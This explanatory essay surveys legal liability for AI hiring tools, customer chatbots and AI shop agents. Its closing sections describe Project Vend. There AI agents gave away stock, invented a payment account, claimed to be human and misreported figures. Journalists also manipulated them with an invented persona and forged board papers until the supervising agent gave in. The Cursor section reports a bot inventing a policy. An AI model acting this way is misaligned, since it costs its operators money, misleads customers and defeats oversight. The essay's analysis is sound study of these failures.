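Lin did accept that Workday could be its customers' legal agent. The federal laws on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company falls under this definition when an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform, and that rejecting applicants is such a function. The company is then directly liable for discrimination, as an employer would be. The statutes do not distinguish between using software to do the job and using staff who read résumés.

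This rule does not cover most software vendors. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over forty, the employer has discriminated, and the spreadsheet's maker is not its legal agent. According to Mobley, Workday's tools were different because they helped choose which applicants advanced.

At the hearing, Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that deliberately builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and does not tell its customers. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew about the screening. So if the statutes did not cover vendors, nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

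Lin dismissed the claim that Workday itself had discriminated on purpose, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. Mobley may ask to revive that claim if he finds evidence of intent. The disparate impact claims went forward.

### Disparate impact in numbers

An applicant who claims disparate impact has to identify a specific practice, show that a protected group fares significantly worse under it than others do, and show that the practice causes the difference.

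| Age group | Applicants | Advanced to interview | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 40 and over | 100 | 18 | 18% |

The older group's rate is 60% of the younger group's (18 divided by 30). Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 80%, as a sign of adverse impact. The tool would have had to advance 24 older applicants to reach that level. The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group, but lawyers have applied the same comparison to age.

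Four-fifths is only a rule of thumb, so courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the tool treated both groups alike, a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred. In an age case, the employer can still defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, such as experience with a particular machine.

Suppose a firm hires six people a year from 60 applicants, 40 of them under forty and 20 older. If it hires four younger people and two older ones, both groups have a selection rate of 10%. If it hires five younger people and one older one instead, the rates are 12.5% and 5%, and the firm fails the comparison badly. Choosing six applicants at random would result in at most one older hire in about 34% of years.

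A biased tool is just as easy to miss. If it gave each older applicant half a younger applicant's chance of being chosen at each hire, the firm would still hire two or more older people, and so pass, in about 36% of years.

Counting everyone the tool screened gives more data than counting hires. But at 60 applicants a year, the firm would need five years to collect the 300 in the table, and the vendor may have changed the software several times by then. Workday says more than 11,500 organizations use its software (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). A vendor that could pool its customers' results, and knew or could estimate applicants' ages, could detect a bias that no small customer would see in its own data.

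### Rulings since 2025

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, so other applicants would receive a notice inviting them to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applied a lenient test, under which the plaintiffs needed only a plausible case that they were in a similar position.

The collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and did not recommend them. It excludes applicants whom the software filtered only by the employer's own criteria, because the software then did only what a spreadsheet could do. In July 2025 Judge Lin included applicants processed with the HiredScore features and postponed deciding Workday's argument that HiredScore is a separate product with different algorithms.

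Just over 15,000 people have joined the collective. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), an essay in the Stanford Law Review Online, describes it as aggregating about 1.1 billion applications, but that figure is Workday's count of all applications rejected through its software in the period. One person may have sent hundreds of them, and many never went through an AI feature.

On March 6, 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue for disparate impact, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. Two federal appeals courts, whose territories include Chicago and Atlanta, have ruled the other way, so the same claim would probably fail there. Chang notes that Workday asked on March 27 for permission to appeal immediately. It can also raise the issue on appeal after a final judgment.

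Another dispute was whether applicants who live outside California could sue under the state's discrimination law. On June 22, 2026, Lin let them proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. At an earlier hearing, she had called the company's resistance to California law "odd". Its argument seemed to expose it instead to "the laws of all 50 states and countries around the world", the legal news service Law360 reported in *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

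The June ruling also revived a disability claim by a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer. Lin had dismissed it in March because the complaint did not explain how software could have detected either condition. The new version alleges that the tools picked up patterns of medical leave, treatment and recovery, according to HR Dive, a trade publication.

Workday has won the main disputes over evidence. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The court also refused the plaintiffs' request for the applicant records of Workday's customers, because the customers own those records. In July it added that Workday does not possess the records either, although they are stored on its servers, because customers keep them in password-protected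 accounts that Workday's contracts bar it from freely opening. Strydom (2026) describes both rulings in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*.

In September the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action, which would include everyone affected unless they opted out. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they had obtained contained no ages. This may be partly because of the rulings that denied the plaintiffs access to the customers' records.

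Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. But this compares only people who joined a lawsuit because employers had rejected them, and they would report rejections from both groups whether or not the tools were biased. Similar rejection rates among all applicants to the two groups would be strong evidence for Workday. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that any Workday tool discriminates.

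### The delegation argument and its weak points

Only one trial judge has so far allowed the legal-agent theory to proceed. Chang's essay defends it in detail. The discrimination statutes do not define "agent", and the Supreme Court reads undefined legal terms in their traditional common-law sense, which here requires consent on both sides and control by the employer. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has consented, and Workday has agreed to act for it, so only the employer's control is in doubt.

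Employers cannot see or direct how the software scores people, so the vendor looks more like an independent business than a legal agent. Chang replies that the *right* to control is enough to make the vendor an agent, even if nobody uses it, and that employers keep this right because they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a score or end the contract.

The reply may be too broad, since almost any customer can end a contract. If that counts as control, then the delegation of a hiring decision is almost the only thing that distinguishes Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. Lin's own reasoning also contains some tension, because one of her grounds for holding Workday answerable was that its customers were not alleged to have tight control over it. An appeals court that applies the common-law definition strictly could reverse her on this point.

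Chang would decide hard cases by how much weight a score carries in practice. The vendor would be a legal agent if recruiters almost never overrule the software, but not if they treat the score as one consideration among several. The Amsterdam court asked a similar question about Uber's reviewers in Kraków. This test relies on what people did rather than on the contract's terms, but it makes a vendor's liability depend on how carefully its customers' recruiters work, which the vendor may be unable to observe.

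Vendors object that such liability would cripple the software industry. Chang answers that recruiters and staffing agencies have been subject to it for decades, and that vendors and employers can settle by contract who bears the cost. A large employer can negotiate those terms, but a café usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

The essay also cites the agreement among Lin's order, the plaintiffs' latest complaint and California's October 2025 regulations as support, and calls their drafters independent. This overstates the evidence, because the complaint and the regulations both came after the order, and plaintiffs' lawyers naturally adopt a theory that a judge has accepted.

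For small firms, the theory's limits may matter most. According to Chang, a company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download is not the legal agent of an employer that runs the model itself. Chang also cites a defamation suit in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, and argues that the user who wrote the prompt and judged the answer remained the decision-maker. A café owner who pastes sixty résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five may therefore bear sole responsibility for the result. A vendor's AI recruiting agent that rejects applicants by itself looks much more like Workday's tools as Mobley describes them.

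### Should the vendor or the employer answer?

The main argument for making the vendor liable is that it can do more than its customers to find and correct bias. It builds the scoring model, can test it on far more people than any customer can, and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Customers can't inspect the model, and small ones can't detect bias from their own results. If only employers were liable, the vendor would have less reason to look for faults because its customers would pay any damages.

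Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, because its customers choose and configure the features they use and their recruiters decide whom to reject. This argument is strong when a customer's settings cause the harm. A vendor can't know that a café has told its software to exclude anyone with a two-year gap in employment, a rule that may disproportionately affect women who have raised children. The employer is also the only party an applicant can easily identify, since a rejection email rarely names the software.

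Neither argument justifies excusing the other party. The fairest division would hold the vendor responsible for faults in its model, and the employer for its settings and for relying on the score. The law as Lin reads it partly follows this division, because it protects a vendor that merely applies the employer's criteria. But it does not give the employer the same protection when the fault is in the vendor's model.

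Under the statutes, an employer's legal agents can be liable as well as the employer. Lin also cited a 1978 Supreme Court decision that an employer cannot avoid its responsibilities by delegating a discriminatory program to someone else. In disparate impact cases, an employer's ignorance of the bias is not a defense. Suing only Workday gave Mobley one defendant instead of a hundred, but it does not protect the employers from being sued. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut law has barred employers from defending a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of automated technology, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

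A firm with twelve employees is too small to be covered by the main federal discrimination laws, and these laws cover an employer's legal agent only if the employer is large enough to be covered. An applicant whom the firm's software rejects may therefore have no federal disparate impact claim against the firm or the software vendor. California's discrimination law does cover the firm, and the state's supreme court held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable under that law when it acts as an employer's legal agent.

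Strydom, who advises employers in New Zealand, concludes from the privilege ruling that an employer cannot count on the vendor's bias tests to defend its own decisions and needs its own record of which features it turned on, what criteria it set and why. Unlike Workday's largest customers, a small firm can also read every application the software rejected, which takes about a day for sixty applicants.

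### Two suits outside the Workday pattern

In *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, which was settled, the employer had set the age cutoffs that the software applied automatically. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that the software had rejected more than 200 applicants because of them. One woman discovered the cutoff when she reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details and got an interview. Under Lin's reasoning, a vendor whose software merely applied such a cutoff would not have been liable.

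In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in a California state court on January 20, 2026, job applicants are suing a vendor whose software compiles profiles of applicants and scores them. The plaintiffs argue that these amount to consumer reports, like a credit check, and that Eightfold broke federal and state reporting laws by not telling people about them. They do not have to show that anyone's score was discriminatory. Chang suggests that their lawyers chose this route because Eightfold only recommends candidates to a recruiter, which makes it harder to call the company a legal agent.

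The outcome could also affect employers. Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer of any size that uses a consumer report must first get the applicant's written permission, and must give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. If the plaintiffs win, a café that uses a similar scoring service might have to do both.

### Hiring rules in four places

Federal agencies have largely stopped overseeing bias in automated hiring. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, and the EEOC has deleted its guidance on hiring algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order did not change the statutes, so applicants can still sue, and state and city rules now matter more.

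| Place | Status in December 2026 | Main rule | Smallest employer covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | In force since October 1, 2025 | Discrimination law applies to automated decision systems; employers keep the data for four years | 5 employees |
| Illinois | In force since January 1, 2026 | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; employers must disclose its use | 1 employee |
| New York City | Enforced since July 5, 2023 | Yearly independent bias audit and notice to candidates | No minimum |
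| Colorado | New act signed May 14, 2026 | Replaces the AI Act of 2024 | Depends on the new act |

California's regulations define a legal agent as anyone who performs a traditional function of an employer on its behalf, including through an automated decision system. They also make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Illinois forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic.

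New York City's audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity but not by age or disability. This gap matters for a case like Mobley's, because a tool could pass the audit and still screen out older applicants. An audit may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which gives small employers some help. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and from $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Mills reports that the state comptroller nevertheless found the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because officials misrouted complaints.

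Colorado's rules are the hardest to state with confidence. The legislature postponed its 2024 act to June 30, 2026, and then replaced it with SB 26-189. Mills describes the law as requiring vendors and employers to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but that was the standard in the 2024 act. Employers in Colorado should check the new act for its duties and starting date before relying on that description.

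## Air Canada's chatbot and promises made to customers

Customers misled by a chatbot usually have a screenshot of its exact words, whereas rejected applicants rarely learn what software did with their applications. The dispute is therefore over whether the business must honor what the chatbot said. In the best-known case, about a discounted air fare, Air Canada denied responsibility and lost.

### The bereavement fare

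Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot's answer, quoted in the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept requests after the trip.

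Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way (all sums in this case are Canadian dollars). There was no evidence that the two discussed applying for it after travelling. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, and applied for the reduced fare on November 17. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund.

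Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline never explained this argument. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up its effect as a claim that the chatbot was a legal person, and people often retell his summary as the airline's own claim. He called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The argument would have been weak even if a human had given the answer, since companies are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers.

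Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal ground for the complaint. Rivers treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements and does not depend on any contractual promise.

| What the customer must prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The business owed a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a consumer |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The answer contradicted the airline's policy |
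| It made the statement negligently | Air Canada had not taken reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on it | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare |

A better-prepared business might have contested the third element. The standard is reasonable care, not perfection. Air Canada did not say what kind of chatbot it used. An owner who had tested a chatbot on refund questions and kept the results could at least have offered them as evidence of reasonable care.

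Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. The decision contains two $10 addition errors, so the damages should have been $20 higher based on its own figures.

The decision carries almost no weight as precedent. The tribunal is an online body for claims up to $5,000, as AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal* explains, and Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case* likens it to a small claims court. Its decisions do not bind judges in British Columbia or Ohio. Rivers decided the case on written submissions without an oral hearing, and an employee, not a lawyer, represented the airline. The airline argued its defence poorly and might have done better with a good one.

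### Rulings with more weight behind them

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeals court, reached a similar result on May 12, 2026. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a website chatbot that booked appointments and answered questions. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that when asked about the two doctors who ran the company, the chatbot described them as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association sued. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, so it did not need a rule about liability for someone else's wrongs.

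The association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, won an order against using the false titles, not compensation. Such an order can be hard to comply with for a company that relies on a language model, because the model may produce the same false title again when a question is worded differently. The judgment was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026). A Munich court took a similar view of search engines on May 28, 2026, holding in LG München I (2026) that AI-written overviews are the operator's own content and that the operator is directly liable for false claims they contain about a company.

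A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025, finding a company not liable for a promise made by its AI app. A user had asked the general-purpose app about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the app insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that the app could not make a binding promise itself and was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. The court also found that the company had not used the app to convey any intention to pay, that the user could not reasonably rely on the promise, and that he had suffered no actual harm.

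The two results can be reconciled because the chatbots had different purposes. The Chinese company offered a general-purpose chatbot, and no sensible person would think the company had decided to insure its users against wrong answers. Aesthetify put its chatbot on its own website to describe its own business. A café that uses an ordering assistant is in the same position as Aesthetify.

### Cursor's invented policy

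In April 2025 the AI support bot for Cursor, a coding tool from the young company Anysphere, told a customer about a restriction that did not exist, the opposite of the Air Canada chatbot's mistake of offering too much. Customers had found that switching between computers logged them out. When one wrote to support, the bot replied by email under the name "Sam" that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription", as eWeek quotes it.

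The customer posted the reply on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), others then reported canceling their subscriptions, and some complained that the company had passed a bot off as a person. Nobody published a count of the cancellations.

Michael Truell, a cofounder, apologized on both forums and wrote, "We have no such policy." The company refunded the customer who had reported the problem and began labeling AI replies to support emails, though it kept AI as the first filter. It also fixed the underlying cause, a bug that opened unwanted sessions on slow connections. These details come from a report in The Register that Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces. The company recovered well, and in June 2026 SpaceX said it would go ahead with buying Cursor for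 $60 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

A lawsuit would have done little for these customers, who had each lost perhaps a month's subscription. They got a quick correction because they were programmers who discussed the problem in public. If a café's agent wrongly tells someone that a deposit is not refundable, that person will probably believe it and go elsewhere. Owners therefore hear much less about wrongful refusals than about errors that favor customers, because those customers turn up to claim what the agent offered.

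### How software makes a contract

Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a policy. An AI agent that negotiates can do something more expensive, which is to agree to a price.

The main US law on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has enacted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but the term does not make the program a legal agent. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, in the words of the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*. A program and a person can also form one. A federal statute, which applies in New York too, recognizes these contracts if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

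According to the official commentary, the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine". The law firm Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. A vendor could build a purchasing agent that favors a partner's shop over a cheaper one. Proskauer also gives the example of an agent that is told to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs. The buyer may well have to pay the seller and then try to recover the money from the vendor. The vendor's terms often disclaim responsibility and may require the buyer to cover claims against the vendor. Vendors also try to prevent such errors and keep logs of what their agents do, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*.

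The uniform act's special rule for errors protects only people. If a customer types 40 lunches instead of 4, and the café's agent gives no chance to correct the order, the customer can cancel by promptly telling the café and returning, unused, anything received. If the café's own agent makes the error, the café has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Some shops do not want AI agents as customers. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shopped in users' Amazon accounts at their request, allegedly without identifying itself as an AI agent. In August 2026, a federal appeals court reversed an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the federal hacking statute "contemplates access by a person", according to Ballard Spahr (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that this was a preliminary view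 of Amazon's chances. The ruling concerned hacking law and did not decide when an AI agent's purchases bind the person who sent it.

### Did the agent have authority to agree?

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an employer who tells a human sales clerk never to give discounts may still have to honor one if the employer's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the clerk could grant it. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that the doctrine already covers chatbots. The business chooses the chatbot, puts its brand on it and can monitor it, while the customer cannot tell whether a promise is authorized.

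That is a good reason for making the business pay in many cases, but the doctrine of apparent authority applies only by analogy, because software cannot be a legal agent. It also suits chatbots badly because apparent authority has to come from what the business does, and an agent cannot create it by vouching for itself. If a customer asks the chatbot whether it may give discounts and it says yes, that answer does little to establish its authority in law.

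Hinojosa's own example, an anonymous account posted on Reddit in February 2026, tests the argument. A customer of a small British business spent an hour persuading its chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, but the checkout rejected it. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, paid a deposit and put the code in the order comments. The owner canceled the order and refunded the deposit. No court ruled on the dispute, but a customer who has to argue for an hour, and then finds that the code does not work, has good reason to doubt that the business agreed to the discount.

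### An agent that agrees to 90 percent off

Suppose the café's AI agent takes catering orders. An office asks for forty lunches priced at $25 each, $1,000 in total, and the agent agrees to sell them all for $100. The ingredients alone cost $400.

There appears to be a contract, so the owner's best defence is mistake. Under the usual American rule, a business can undo a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake makes the bargain materially worse for it, and it did not bear the risk of that mistake. The customer must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), California's supreme court released a car dealer from selling a Jaguar that a newspaper had advertised for $12,000 less than the dealer intended, even though the buyer had not known of the error.

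If the office manager pressed the agent for an hour until it agreed, the defence should succeed. The defence is weaker if the agent sent the offer unprompted, as a welcome discount for new customers, and the manager accepted it. A 90 percent discount would still be suspicious, but businesses do run unusual promotions. The customer could also argue that an owner who lets software set prices has accepted the risk of bad ones, a point American courts have not settled.

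The amount at stake depends on the legal route. Say the café cancels the day before, and the office pays another caterer $1,200.

| If the court finds | The café owes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A binding contract | $1,100 | The office paid $1,200 instead of $100 |
| Negligent misrepresentation only | $200 | Given the right price, it would have paid the café $1,000 |
| A mistake that undoes the contract | Any deposit | Neither side has to perform |

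In Moffatt's case the choice of route made little difference, because the tribunal measured the loss against the fare the chatbot had led Moffatt to expect. With the lunches, it changes the bill more than fivefold. If the owner notices only after the office has eaten them, nobody can return them, and accepting the $300 loss on ingredients may be cheaper than arguing.

The result could be different if the office had also used an AI agent. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court upheld the trades because the person who wrote the program that profited had not known that the other side would be trading by mistake. An owner's defence might likewise fail if nobody on the other side knew about the mistake.

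A 10% discount would be worse in one respect, because no customer would suspect an error and so the café would have to honor it. Twenty such orders a month would cost the café $2,000. The AI shopkeeper in Project Vend lost money through sales that looked ordinary but were below cost.

### Whether disclaimers work

Air Canada tried to rely on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal a copy, so Rivers found the defence unproven, without ruling out that such terms could work. He rejected the argument that a link to the correct page was enough. Many small businesses rely on much the same thing when they put "see our terms" under a chat window.

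The Hangzhou company did better. It had placed conspicuous notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the app, and the court counted these toward meeting its duty of care. The lawyer Ivy Liang concludes that clear warnings are essential. But the company also showed it had taken technical steps to improve accuracy, and the user had lost nothing, so the case is weak evidence that a notice alone would protect anyone.

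Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should have no effect, because a business could otherwise save money on staff while customers bore the losses from its chatbot's errors. That seems right for a general warning that AI can make mistakes, when the business has invited customers to ask the chatbot about its prices, but it goes too far for a specific notice. If the café's chat window states that only the owner can approve a discount above 10%, the customer knows the limit of the agent's authority, just as they would from a sign beside a till. Consumer law may still override a notice that is unfair or hard to see, and a notice doesn't help a customer whose refund the agent has wrongly refused.

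## Project Vend, a shop run by one AI agent and supervised by another

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, had an AI agent run a small shop for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The agent made many concessions like the one in the hypothetical order of forty lunches for $100, though smaller. The shop lost money, and the companies later put a second AI agent over the first as chief executive. An owner with no time to review an agent's decisions might want the same arrangement, because a second agent would probably cost much less than a human manager.

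### A refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. It started with some money, instructions to make a profit, and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder.

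Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout, and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. When it emailed wholesalers, the emails went to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling the agent. Andon Labs employees also restocked the shop, and the company charged by the hour for physical work that Claudius requested.

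### Tungsten cubes and discount codes

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business. The agent quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items. Its main weakness was pricing. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes to sell for less than it had paid.

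Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, and it gave some items away, including a cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up nearly all its customers. With that discount, the shop would lose money on any item that cost it more than three-quarters of the normal price. For example, a snack bought for $8 and normally sold for $10 would sell for $7.50. When an employee questioned the discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

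Claudius also missed chances to earn money. When someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though six cans sell for $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Overnight on March 31 it began claiming to be a person, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders while wearing a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic could not explain what triggered this.

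The company attributed many of the losses to poor tools and loose instructions. It suspected that the model was generous because its training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to do what people asked.

### Better tools and a fixed routine

*Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December follow-up, covers the second phase. Claudius ran on newer models, first Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, a browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. It could use payment links to collect money before ordering anything. It still could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to check with a human before every purchase.

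Anthropic also required Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

The business mostly stopped having weeks with a loss and expanded to New York and London, but it still could not reliably profit from even its most popular items. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, many of which earned a decent margin. Anthropic thinks this worked partly because Clothius had a clearly separate job, which let Claudius focus on food and drink.

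### Seymour Cash, chief executive

The new chief executive, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, set Claudius targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash said it had to approve all financial decisions and banned prices with a margin below 50%. In the same message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when the correct figure was $12,350.80. The error is small, but an owner relying on an AI supervisor's reports would not expect to have to check its arithmetic.

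After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. A high approval rate alone does not prove careless review, since a subordinate may learn to ask only for reasonable things, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled in the same period.

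A refund usually costs the shop more than a discount. On a $10 item, a 20% discount costs $2 and a full refund costs $10. If a shop goes from 100 such discounts and 10 refunds to 20 discounts and 30 refunds, it saves $160 on discounts but loses another $200 on refunds. Anthropic did not publish the counts, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real shop, but a supervisor that watched only the discounts would have reported a success.

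The two agents also sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic tightened their instructions. Anthropic judged that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its chief executive, and that the routine and the research tools had helped much more. That is plausible, but Project Vend was not a controlled experiment. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the same months, no second shop ran without Cash for comparison, and customers had begun to tire of asking for deals.

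### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

In November 2025 Anthropic let outsiders try both setups. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes three weeks in which the newspaper's journalists tried hard to ruin the business. The agent started with $1,000. In the first version, which used the older Sonnet 3.7, a human had to approve each purchase.

At first Claudius refused to order a PlayStation or cigarettes. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter, Katherine Long, sent more than 140 messages and persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced two hours of free goods. When a colleague then cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, Claudius set every price to zero. It also obtained a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. By then it was more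 than $1,000 in debt.

The approval gate covered purchases but not prices, so Claudius could give away the whole stock without anyone's consent. The gate also didn't stop the PlayStation purchase, but this is weak evidence against approval gates because the columnist running the trial approved purchases and had less reason than an owner to protect the shop's balance.

The second version used Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as chief executive, and let Claudius place orders of up to $80 on its own. It refused price cuts for a while. Long then posted forged company papers, including minutes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended Cash's approval authority and halted all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash that this looked like fraud. Cash replied that Long must get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should not comply until then. After more discussion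 between the agents, Cash accepted the board's decision and everything was free again.

Cash's first answer was correct, and a human manager could hardly have given a better one, but the agents did not stick to it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation had filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, causing it to lose track of its goals and rules. Anthropic also told The Wall Street Journal that this model had fewer safeguards than the ones it offers the public. Persuasion would not have worked on an ordinary program that kept prices fixed until a real person confirmed the change.

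### Why the supervisor made the same mistakes

Anthropic explained Cash's weaknesses by pointing out that both agents ran on the same underlying model. The effect on oversight is easiest to see as a multiplication:

chance that a mistake takes effect = chance that the agent makes it × chance that the supervisor misses it, given that the agent has made it

If Claudius makes a bad concession in 10 of every 100 requests, a supervisor that misses one bad concession in ten will let one through. But a supervisor with the same weakness as Claudius may miss eight of the ten, even if it catches nine out of ten errors of other kinds. Testing such a supervisor on mistakes in general would therefore overstate how well it catches the mistakes Claudius actually makes.

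Two copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge because they had the same training. An engineer at Anthropic proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price. Cash praised the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. Neither agent recalled that a 1958 federal law bans trading in onion futures, and a human colleague had to tell them. The copies also share a tendency to please. Latent Space's *Reality*, an interview with Andon Labs' founders, lists among its topics why multi-agent systems can drift back into "helpful assistant" behavior.

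A different model would not solve the separate problem of getting information. Cash learned of the board papers from Claudius, and neither agent could go to a board member's desk and ask about them. Claudius also did not always consult Cash. When a member of staff reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It did not mention that the chief executive would have to approve until another employee objected.

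A supervisor built on the same model still has some value. It starts with different instructions and a shorter history, and in the newsroom the two agents recognized the forgery before they gave in. Project Vend had no supervisor from another developer, so it is unclear from the project how much a different model would have helped. Such a model would probably know some things Claudius did not, but it might also give in too easily, because developers train most assistants to be agreeable.

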